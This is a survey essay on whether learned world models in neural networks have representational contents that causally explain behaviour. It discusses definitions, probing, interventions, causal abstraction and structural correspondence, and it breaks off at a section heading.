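# Do learned world models in AI systems have specifiable contents that causally explain their behaviour?

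## What a learned world model is and what it would be for one to have content

In research on artificial neural networks, a world model is an internal state that corresponds to features of the situation the network's inputs come from. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal settings until its outputs score well on some task, so researchers have to study the finished network to find out how it works. Some have found activations that track the pieces on a game board, the walls of a building or the mood of a text.

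Machine-learning engineers freely call such activations representations. As Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, engineers usually use the word for any internal encoding that a model can use. Philosophers of mind use it more strictly, for something that has a content, which is what it is about, and that can be right or wrong.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) illustrates the idea with an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner. A neural network receives camera images of a living room and sends signals to the robot's motors. Somewhere in between, the network may hold a simplified floor plan with the robot's position on it. If it does, there are two questions about that internal state. The first is what it represents, if anything. It might represent the robot's place in the room, or only the look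 of the wall ahead. The second is whether the fact that it represents this helps explain why the robot turns left at the sofa, or whether a full account of the numbers in the network and their effects would explain the turn completely without it.

### A definition in symbols

Li and colleagues wanted a definition that experimenters could test. It uses the following symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the vacuum cleaner |
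|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the real living room, with the robot in it |
| α | the observation function, from W to X | the camera |
| X | the space of inputs | camera images |
| f₁ | the first part of the network's computation, from X to Z | the layers up to a chosen point |
| Z | the space of internal states | the activations at that point |
| f₂ | the rest of the computation, from Z to Y | the remaining layers |
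| Y | the space of outputs | signals to the motors |
| g | a simple readout, from Z to M | a formula that turns activations into a position |
| M | the model | positions on the floor plan |
| φ₁ | the modelling function, from W to M | the rule that assigns the real robot its place on the plan |

The whole network computes f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where the circle means "apply the right-hand function first". Suppose the robot stands two metres from the window and one metre from the door. The modelling function φ₁ leaves out the carpet, the light and the dust, and returns the pair (2, 1). The position can also be computed in three steps. The camera (α) produces an image, f₁ turns the image into activations, and g turns the activations into a position. The internal space Z contains a world model when both methods give the same result, so that φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

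As it stands, anything would satisfy this equation, because one could pick any g, define φ₁ as whatever g ∘ f₁ ∘ α produces, and call the result a world model. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For g, the usual choice is a linear function, a weighted sum of activations. A very complicated g might do the computation itself, in which case we would learn little about the network from its success. Simplicity is harder to define for φ₁, because nobody has a mathematical description of, say, a living room. Li and colleagues suggest accepting functions that a person can readily understand, which in practice are often the judgements of human labellers, and they concede that this class is vague.

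### Conditions that exclude trivial cases

Even if we allow only simple functions, a model can be recoverable from Z just because it was already in the input X. Suppose the manufacturer installs a radio beacon that feeds the robot's coordinates straight into the network. A readout will find the coordinates in Z, but the network didn't have to compute them. Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* only if no comparably simple function recovers it directly from X.

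This condition matters in more cases than one might expect. Counts of how often words occur near one another already contain a rough linear model of some geography and some social relations. Li and colleagues therefore think more work is needed to show that the linear traces of places and dates in language models are learned. They take another example from dynamical systems. A theorem by Floris Takens implies that 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the state of a system with n dimensions. A network trained on such measurements might appear to have discovered the hidden system when the data already contained the reconstruction.

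The output can also make a finding trivial. If engineers train the network to report the robot's position, it is no surprise that its inner layers encode position. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can recover it from the output Y. *Emergent* here does not mean that the model appeared suddenly during training, which is another common use of the word.

Neither condition ensures that the model affects the network's output. The space Z might have two parts, one containing a perfect floor plan and the other containing everything that the later layers use, in which case the floor plan would have no effect. A *causally complete* model determines the network's whole output, meaning that there is a function φ₂ from M to Y such that φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. Li and colleagues expect this only in small synthetic tasks, such as addition on a clock face. For larger systems, they ask that the model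 determine some aspect A of the output. If h is the function that extracts this aspect, the requirement is h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g. The aspect must also vary, because any model determines a constant one.

Their example of this weaker *causal* world model is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network generated negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. Although the neuron controls the sentiment of the text, it rarely determines the next character.

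The causal equation can hold even when the later layers never use the part of Z that g reads, as the idle floor plan shows. If both parts of Z carry the robot's position, the equation can hold for every state that ordinary camera images produce. Li and colleagues therefore advise also testing it on states that such images don't produce, which requires changing the activations directly.

Their last condition, for a *local* world model, is weaker because it requires the equations to hold only in some situations. The vacuum cleaner's floor plan might satisfy them in furnished rooms but not on a patio. They suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

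### What the definition leaves out

The definition concerns the present state of the world and does not require the network to work out what would happen if the robot moved forward. Many researchers use "world model" to mean something that can make such predictions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, treats predicting the next state from a current state and an action as the core of a world model. It also finds that the technical meaning varies between communities, so that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its generated frames look and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task. Li and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker, present-state definition as a foundation for later work on actions.

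They also chose to look inside the network instead of at its performance. A lookup table could give the correct next board for every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe, but it seems unhelpful to credit the table with a model of the game.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, count a network as having learned a world model if it recovers the hidden variables that generate its inputs, up to some simple transformation. Their definition doesn't require later layers to use what the network has recovered, which is a serious omission for the question of explanation. The definition by Li and colleagues is more useful here because it treats use as a separate condition that a network can fail to meet.

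### Vehicle, content and error

Neither definition involves meaning. Asking about meaning requires a distinction that philosophers treat as basic, between a representation's vehicle and its content. The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that does the representing. In the robot vacuum cleaner, it is a pattern of activations in one layer. The *content* is how the vehicle represents things as being, for example that the robot is two metres from the window. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, ties content to a "satisfaction condition", the condition under which the state represents accurately, which here is that the robot really is two metres from the window.

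Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, often blur the distinction between a network's internal states and what those states represent. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field's common term "feature" sometimes refers to a direction in the space of activations and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Finding out which directions a network uses is a separate project from finding out what they represent.

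Some representations direct action instead of describing. Suppose another part of the network holds the coordinates of the charging dock while the robot heads home. That state is satisfied when the robot reaches the dock, and it is not false before then. In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) calls descriptive content indicative and directive content imperative. A readout g could return the same pair of numbers in both cases, so we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the state means "the robot is here" or "go here". Martínez also distinguishes the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what content a representation has.

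*Misrepresentation* occurs when a vehicle has a content that does not match the world. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) gives the example of a rat whose brain cells track its location. If the cells misrepresent where the rat is, it sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food. Shea takes this to be typical of how content explains behaviour, with correct representation explaining success and misrepresentation explaining failure. He finds this puzzling because correctness depends on facts outside the animal, which seem to make no difference to how one cell drives another.

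Li and colleagues do not define accuracy, but their notation is enough to define it. If w is the condition of the room at some moment and z is the network's internal state, then z is accurate when g(z) = φ₁(w) and misrepresents the robot's position when the two differ.

This works only if the original equation holds approximately rather than exactly. If φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α held without exception, every state that the camera produced would be accurate by definition, and the robot could never be wrong about where it was. Li and colleagues intend their equations as good approximations, because real networks are rarely perfect. An error is then a case where the two sides of the equation differ.

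The gap need not be called an error. Suppose that when the robot is in front of a large wall mirror, the readout places it three metres too far into the room. We could say that the state misrepresents the position, but we could also choose a more complicated modelling function, "position, except in front of the mirror, where it is position plus three metres", which fits the network perfectly and implies no error. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the same point in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which is about when a simple causal model correctly predicts the effects of experimental changes to a complex system. They argue that the possibility of misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some models to others that may fit better. They mention two possible grounds for this preference. Simpler models may predict new cases better, and the wider system may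 tend to correct the odd response as a mistake. Requiring φ₁ to be simple helps to exclude the mirror clause, but the researchers impose that requirement, and much of the philosophical dispute is about whether anything in the robot supports it.

g(z) may also differ from φ₁(w) because the readout is poor. The system's behaviour helps to distinguish a poor readout from an error in the internal state. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) discuss a robot hand that grasps at empty air. They write that a reasonable guess is that some internal state had the effect it would have had if an object were there. Likewise, if the vacuum cleaner steers as though it were three metres further on, the error is in its internal state rather than in the researchers' readout.

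### Finding a model that nobody put there

Designers build some world models into AI systems. In model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and plans ahead, they supply a model of the environment or add a module to learn one, so they know where the model is. Other world models arise without being designed, while a network learns something else. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) lists studies that looked for such models in networks for Othello, chess, checkers and mazes.

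*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes the real system most like the vacuum cleaner. The researchers trained agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents had no vision or mapping module, only a general-purpose network with a memory, and they received the coordinates of the goal and their own position and heading. They reached the goal in about 95% of attempts in houses they had never visited. Because position was among the inputs, finding it in the memory would not show a learned model in the sense of Li and colleagues. Finding information about walls could be evidence of one, because the agents could detect walls only by bumping into them.

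A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a chosen feature from a network's activations. They record activations for many inputs, label each record with the true value of the feature, fit the probe on some of the records and test it on the rest, leaving the network unchanged. The readout g is a probe. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell from an agent's memory whether its last action had caused a collision. The probe was right 98% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. They also trained a separate network to draw floor plans from the memory. The overlap with the true plans averaged 32.5%, against 12.5% for the memory of an untrained agent that they had moved along the same paths. This comparison separates what training added from what any network of the same shape would retain. The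 drawing network also relied on regularities in how houses are laid out, so not everything in the drawings came from the memory. In agents with a depth camera, the researchers found no convincing evidence of such maps. A successful probe shows that information is present and easy to extract but, as Baker and colleagues stress, it cannot show that the system uses the information.

An *intervention* is an experimental change to a network's activations, made to see how its later processing and output change. The simplest kind holds an activation at a chosen value whatever the input, as Radford and colleagues did with their neuron. Another kind, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, gives part of the network the value it would have had on a different input. For the vacuum cleaner, an experimenter could leave the camera facing the window and replace the position state with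 one recorded beside the sofa. If the robot then turns as it would beside the sofa, the later layers use that state, and in the way we would expect if it represented position. If the robot just stalls, we learn that the state matters but very little about what it represents. In Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game, edits of this sort change the predicted moves in the expected way.

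Wijmans and colleagues ran a related experiment in which they copied an agent's final memory into a second agent at the start of the same route. The second agent took shortcuts. Its efficiency score, which compares successful routes with the shortest possible one, was 85.0%, against 62.9% for the first agent. It also scored 13 points higher than agents that started with an empty memory or an untrained agent's memory. But the researchers had trained the second agent to work with transplanted memories. The result is strong evidence that the memory holds usable information about the layout of the house, but weaker evidence about how the first agent used that information.

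### Where the views divide

Philosophers disagree about what else the vacuum cleaner's state would need in order to have content. On one family of views, the state has content if it carries information about position, the network uses this information and the state can be wrong. Another family appeals to structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states preserve relations among places in the room, or to teleosemantics, in which content depends on what training or design shaped the state to do. On a third, content comes from outside the state, from the purposes of the person explaining, the system's behaviour as a whole or social practice. The experiments bear on narrower disputes: whether networks use the information that probes can read, whether agents act on internal plans and predictions, whether one content can be singled out from its rivals, whether a language model's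 states concern the world or only text, and whether a network has one coherent model or a collection of rules of thumb. All of these disputes raise the question of whether the content itself helps explain why the vacuum cleaner turns at the sofa, or whether only the state that carries the content does.

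## The view that a state has content when it carries information, is used and can be wrong

On the first family of views, a state has content when it carries information, is used and can be wrong. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns these conditions into experiments. Harding took them from existing philosophical accounts, including Shea's, and regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete definition.

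### Three criteria and their tests

Harding starts with a network and a task, which is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Like Li and colleagues, she divides the network at a chosen layer into an upstream and a downstream part. She takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs, because the activations for one input are informative only relative to a way of decoding them.

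The *information* criterion is that this pattern carries information about some property Z, for example whether a noun is singular or plural. The test is whether a probe can predict the property. The reason this works can be put in a formula:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before we see the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty afterwards. The difference is the information that the activations carry about the property. A probe's expected loss, a standard measure of its error, is never smaller than H(Z | h). If singular and plural nouns are equally common, H(Z) is one bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits would show that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about grammatical number.

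The *use* criterion is that the network uses this information to perform the task. To test it, the experimenter damages the information and checks whether the output gets worse. But nobody knows how the downstream layers decode the activations. Harding therefore proposes training many probes, treating each one as a guess about the decoding, and looking for a change that makes all their predictions less certain, which she calls an ablation. She thinks linear probes and small probes are better guesses because there is some evidence that networks decode their own activations in simple ways.

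The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model, a network trained to predict the next word of a text, is given "the man with the children" and assigns "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the ablation removes information about whether the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model instead assigns 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its output may be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular, so the experiment provides no evidence that the ablation affected the information about number.

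An ablation can also mislead by damaging information it wasn't aimed at. The same activations may carry both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the sentence, so an edit aimed at number could also damage the information about structure. Harding therefore requires that probes for all other properties have nearly the same outputs as before the edit. No experimenter can check every property, so she suggests checking a list of plausible ones, keeping the edit small and comparing it with random edits of the same size. The evidence for a representation is then a matter of degree.

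Harding tests for *misrepresentation* by correcting the suspected error and checking whether the model's output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that BERT has represented "waltzes" as a verb, and edits the activations to move the probes' predictions towards "noun", again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT now rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the suspicion was probably right. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech on any input, it would have no representation of them to correct, which is different from misrepresenting them.

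Some philosophers doubt that the possibility of error should be a condition for having content. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. For example, a vacuum cleaner with an accurate position state can still miss its charging dock if a wheel jams. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says that a theory of content should allow for error, but doubts that this helps to determine which content a state has. They may be right about the definition of representation, but the repair experiment is still worth doing. It tests what the state represents better than an ablation, which mainly shows that the network needs the information, because a repair has to move the output in a direction that the researcher predicted from the supposed content.

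### Do language models meet these conditions?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have placed on representation. They first circulated the paper in 2024, and the models they discuss are now several generations old.

Two of their five conditions are close to Harding's conditions of information and use. They cite successful probes as evidence of information, including probes that read the board from Othello-GPT. They cite interventions as evidence of use, including some on grammatical number. A model that reads "I ate these" should prefer "apples" to "apple" as the next word. If an experimenter edits its state for "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using that state.

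The philosopher Jerry Fodor also required representations to affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. The evidence that AI systems meet this condition is uneven. In an experiment by Musker and Pavlick, GPT-4 read short stories about improvised tools and judged whether each tool counted as, say, a mop. Like human subjects' judgments, its judgments depended more on the object's physical structure and how someone used it than on why someone had made it. This suggests that GPT-4 has a causal model of what makes something a mop, but the experimenters saw only its answers and did not draw that conclusion themselves. The evidence is firmer for a small network trained to do clock arithmetic, because researchers examined the computation itself and found that the network places numbers on a circle and adds them there.

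The last two conditions are that a representation's structure mirrors what it represents and that a selection process produced it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models also meet these conditions, with training as the counterpart of natural selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein's case is strongest for information and use, where researchers have applied probes and interventions to the same network. The evidence for all five conditions comes from different networks, including Othello-GPT, GPT-3, GPT-4 and the clock-arithmetic network. It therefore better supports the claim that networks of this kind can meet each condition than the claim that any one state meets them all. Goldstein and Levinstein do not conclude that language models have beliefs and desires, which they think would require stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence for such dispositions from models' play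 in games suggestive but inconclusive.

### Four standards for belief

A model could represent whether a noun is singular or plural without believing anything. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) consider what would make an internal state belief-like. They have in mind a state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. Economists measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a language model cannot collect winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model, and they give four standards that a state can meet to varying degrees.

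*Accuracy* means that the state is mostly right about statements the model should know. If we credit a model with beliefs partly to explain its success, many of those beliefs should be true. But accuracy on a set of test sentences is weak evidence that the state represents truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences about common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations. The probes had found a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences. In any usable test set, truth will also tend to coincide with properties such as being "true and easy to verify online".

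*Coherence* means that the model's apparent beliefs fit together. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rephrasing a sentence should not change whether the model believes it. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that believes it is even should disbelieve that it is odd. But many properties besides truth are coherent in this sense, including "true in some particular fictional world". Burns and colleagues built a probe based on coherence, and it too proved fragile when Herrmann and Levinstein tested it.

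*Uniformity* means that one method of decoding works for every subject, from cities to numbers. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative phrasings, which is some evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this standard is pragmatic. A model might track truth in a piecemeal way that is useless to researchers, and better methods might later reveal a uniformity that current methods miss.

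*Use* is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If an edit changes a subject from plural to singular, the next verb should change with it. But the effect of a belief also depends on the model's goals, since true beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If an experimenter pushes the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the state as a belief.

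Herrmann and Levinstein match their accuracy criterion to Harding's information criterion, and their use criterion to hers. They consider a separate misrepresentation criterion redundant, because a state that marks sentences as true or false can obviously mark one wrongly. Their coherence and uniformity criteria have no counterpart in her account. They are needed because a belief has to connect with other beliefs, whereas a state that represents whether a noun is singular or plural can function without such connections.

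### Reading out beliefs and goals

Chalmers's programme covers goals as well as beliefs. A *propositional attitude* is a state such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Chalmers argues that knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to understand it. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Someone who knew the whole proposition would still need to know the system's attitude to it, since believing that a war has started is very different from wanting one to start.

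He challenges researchers to build a *thought logging* system, which would record another system's most important attitudes over time. His sample log for a chess program begins with the goal of winning the game. It then records a judgment, with a confidence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, followed by the goal of making that move and the move itself. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, he allows "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal.

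Chalmers says that most theories of mental content appeal to information and use, and reports a common view that neither is enough alone. Information-based accounts work well for perception, where a state can correlate with edges or cats, but less well for concepts such as democracy. Use-based accounts handle abstract concepts better but often leave it unclear which of several contents a state has.

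The methods he reviewed in early 2025 all fell short of thought logging. Probing needs examples for which researchers already know the truth, and standard versions need a separate probe for each proposition. One experiment reduced the need for separate probes by training some to detect names and countries and another to detect which name goes with which country. Together they could recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy". Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are rarely active, do not need a list of propositions in advance, but they mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions. The reasoning that some models write out before they answer contains whole sentences, but it may be incomplete or misstate the reasons for the answer.

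The largest gap was in identifying goals. Researchers had used probes and similar methods to find belief-like states, but it was not obvious how to extend these methods to goals without independent information about what the system's goals were.

### Causal abstraction

Harding tests one state at a time, but to explain a whole computation we also need to know how its states interact. Geiger and colleagues study this using causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that determines its value from the values of others. We run the model by setting the inputs and using the rules to calculate the remaining values. We intervene by replacing a variable's rule with a fixed value and running the model again.

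Their example comes from a test that psychologists use with children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair either match or differ, and the subject must judge whether this relation is the same in both pairs. Humans and chimpanzees can learn to do this, but pigeons have not succeeded.

A simple circuit solves the problem. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. The variable B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 if they differ, and B₂ is defined the same way for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal, which happens when both pairs match or neither does.

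Geiger and colleagues then construct a small neural network by hand. Its first hidden layer has four units:

- H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the members of a pair are equal, both of its hidden units are 0. Otherwise one of them is positive. The second hidden layer compares the pairs:

- K₁ = max(0, H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄) and K₂ = max(0, H₃ + H₄ − H₁ − H₂)
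- K₃ = H₁ + H₂ and K₄ = H₃ + H₄

The output is y = max(0, K₁ + K₂ − 0.99K₃ − 0.99K₄). An output of 0 means "alike" and a positive output means "not alike". If the inputs are only 0 and 1, removing the two −0.99 terms would not change whether the output is 0 or positive. These terms matter when inputs can take other values, because two mismatched pairs may then differ by different amounts.

In the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second does not. The first hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 0). In the second layer, K₂ and K₄ are 1 and the others are 0. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the verdict is "not alike", which is correct.

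To find out what H₃ and H₄ do, we can use an interchange intervention. We take a second input, the donor, whose second pair matches, such as (0, 1, 1, 1). On this input, H₃ and H₄ are both 0. We then run the original input again but hold H₃ and H₄ at their donor values.

| Run | Inputs | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | not alike |
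| Donor | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | not alike |
| Original with the donor's H₃ and H₄ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | alike |

The network's answer changes from "not alike" to "alike". The intervention transferred one intermediate result, that the second pair matches, and the network combined this with its own result for the first pair. The intervention cannot have copied the donor's final answer, which was also "not alike".

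The circuit predicts the flip. To compare it with the network, we need a translation. B₁ is 1 when H₁ = H₂, B₂ is 1 when H₃ = H₄, and C is 1 when the output is 0. We can now reach a prediction in two ways. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, which gives B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1 and C = 1. Or we can translate the intervention first, so that setting H₃ and H₄ to 0 becomes setting B₂ to 1, and then run the circuit on the original input. This also gives B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1 and C = 1. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if the two ways agree for every intervention that the translation covers. In symbols:

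τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level model, here the network, and H is the high-level model, here the circuit. The letter i stands for an intervention on the network, ω translates interventions, and τ translates the resulting values. The 16 possible inputs give 256 ways to choose an original and a donor for the second pair, and the two sides agree in all of them.

Networks that learn from data seldom keep each variable in its own set of units. Geiger and colleagues report that no group of individual units in a trained network corresponded to B₁ or B₂. The researchers found the variables only after rotating the space of activations, which means describing the layer by new axes that each mix several units. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two values stored along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Each unit contains some of both values, but an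 experimenter can change one value without changing the other by working along the tilted axes.

The match is also usually imperfect. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes work on large models as a search for approximate abstraction, where the degree of fit is the share of interchange interventions on which the two models agree. Even a good fit does not establish an interpretation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation but cites recent arguments that it is insufficient. One reason is a recent proof that sufficiently complicated translations can map any algorithm for a task onto almost any network that performs it.

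### What the hidden pair represents

Suppose the second pair of inputs stands for two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. On this view, H₃ and H₄ together represent whether the faces have the same expression. They get this content from B₂, the circuit variable they correspond to, and B₂ gets it from its place between the inputs and the output. When both units are 0, they represent that the expressions are the same, and when the units differ, they represent that the expressions are different.

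The interchange intervention in the table produced a misrepresentation. The faces were different, but H₃ and H₄ were in the state for "same", so the network gave the wrong verdict. Setting H₃ back to 1 would make the verdict correct again, and would be a repair of the kind Harding describes.

The intact network never makes this mistake by itself, but a damaged one could. Suppose the connection from x₃ to H₃ breaks, so that H₃ is always 0. The network still classifies a frown followed by a smile correctly, but it treats a smile followed by a frown as a matching pair. It now gives the wrong answer on 4 of the 16 inputs, and the circuit correctly predicts 75% of the interchange interventions on H₃ and H₄. We would naturally say that the damaged H₃ and H₄ represent sameness and are sometimes wrong. But they make no errors if their content is instead "the second face is not smiling unless the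 first one is", just as the mirror clause left the vacuum cleaner with no errors.

The simpler content may still be the better guide to new cases. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a child who has learned the general circuit with shapes and faces should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, the state we took to represent sameness represented, at best, sameness within a narrower range of things. Assigning a content to a state therefore commits us to predictions about untested cases.

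### Meaning at the edges and the choice of task

All of this assumes that the inputs and outputs already have meaning. Geiger and colleagues state this assumption and set aside the question of how inputs and outputs get their contents. If 1 and 0 stood for lamps that are on or off, the same arithmetic would make H₃ and H₄ represent whether two lamps match, and nothing inside the network would distinguish this case from the one with faces.

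The view also needs someone to choose the task. For Harding, an ablation is evidence of use only if it makes the output worse, and what counts as worse depends on the task. She stipulates the task to avoid settling how a network's states could have meaning independently of human interpretation.

The choice can change the content even when the meaning of each input is fixed. With inputs of 0 and 1, the network's output is 0 exactly when the number of 1s is even. We could therefore describe the network as checking whether the total is even, with H₃ and H₄ representing whether the second pair contains an even number of 1s. No probe or interchange intervention on these inputs could distinguish this description from the one in which the network compares pairs. An input of 2 could distinguish them, because for (1, 1, 2, 0) the total is even but the output is 0.02, which is correct for comparing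 pairs and wrong for checking totals. Whether an input of 2 is a fair test, however, depends on what the task was.

*Representation in large language models* accepts that making representation relative to a task is harmless for Harding's practical purposes, but argues that a general account should avoid it. One way to avoid it would be to let training determine the task, since training optimises a network for a definite measure of success. Harding points out that this is less simple for language models, because they go through several training stages with different measures of success, and people then use them for tasks nobody explicitly trained them to perform.

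## The view that resemblance and training history fix the content

In a second family of views, a system's history determines which task it performs, and therefore what counts as success. Many philosophers who hold such views add that an internal model can represent its subject the way a map does. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, combines these ideas and applies them to language models, drawing mainly on Shea.

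### Maps and structural correspondence

On a map of Wales at a scale of one centimetre to ten kilometres, the dots for Cardiff and Swansea are 6.5 cm apart because the cities are 65 km apart. The other distances fit too, so the pattern of distances on the paper matches the pattern on the ground. Philosophers call such a match a *structural correspondence*. Shea defines it using a function f that assigns each vehicle v to a thing in the world, a relation V between vehicles and a relation H between things:

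V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

For the map, the vehicles are dots, f assigns each dot to its city, V is "within 5 cm of" and H is "within 50 km of". The two relations can be of different kinds. In a neural network, V might be closeness between two activation patterns and H similarity between two colours.

Correspondences of this sort are easy to find. We can take any set of vehicles, pair them in any way we like with an equally large set of things, and stipulate that V holds between two vehicles whenever H holds between their partners. The vehicles then satisfy the definition automatically. Shea gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have one alarm call for eagles, another for leopards and a third for snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes. We can define a relation between the calls that matches this ordering by listing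 the right pairs of calls. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and never compare them, so we have no reason to think that the calls represent height.

The same problem affects a recent claim about neural networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues reported that as models get larger and better, inputs that produce similar activations in one model increasingly do so in another. They suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that we cannot tell what either model represents from a match between their internal patterns. They also cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, although some more modest similarities remained.

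### Two further requirements

Williams takes two requirements from Shea to exclude such cases. The first, *causal sensitivity*, requires later processing to respond to the relation V itself. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and under some mapping their colours will correspond to something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. The second, *success relevance*, requires the system's success to depend on how closely V matches H. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between the activity patterns, the match does not help the frog do anything.

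The model case is Shea's example of *place cells* in the rat's hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, and this co-activation, rather than the cells' arrangement in the brain, corresponds to how the places are laid out. Without it, the rat would have a set of correlations between cells and places but no map. When the rat is resting, the cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes, including routes it is about to take towards food, and the evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan. In Shea's simplified version, the rat runs through several sequences that end at the food and then follows the route with the shortest sequence.

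Here V is co-activation between place cells and H is nearness between places. The planning process responds to co-activation, but not to the cells' colour or their position in the tissue. Its success also depends on whether co-activation matches nearness. If two cells activate each other strongly although a long wall separates their places, the rat will choose a route that seems short in the sequence but is blocked. Shea concludes that the co-activation of two place cells represents that the two places are close together.

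The evidence from artificial networks is less complete. For example, Wijmans and colleagues transplanted whole memories between navigation agents, but they did not test whether the agents respond to relations among the parts of a memory, as rats seem to respond to co-activation.

Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They gave language models questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" In certain layers, the model added a vector, or list of numbers, to its activations, and its provisional answer changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers extracted this vector and added it while the model was processing China, the answer became "Beijing", and with Somalia it became "Mogadishu". In Shea's notation, V would hold between two patterns of activations when the second equals the first plus this vector, and H would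 hold between a country and its capital.

However, the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and it often made the right city more likely without making it the model's answer. Williams also notes that a network might be sensitive to this relation but not to others, such as overall distance between activations, so researchers have to test each proposed correspondence separately.

### How history determines success

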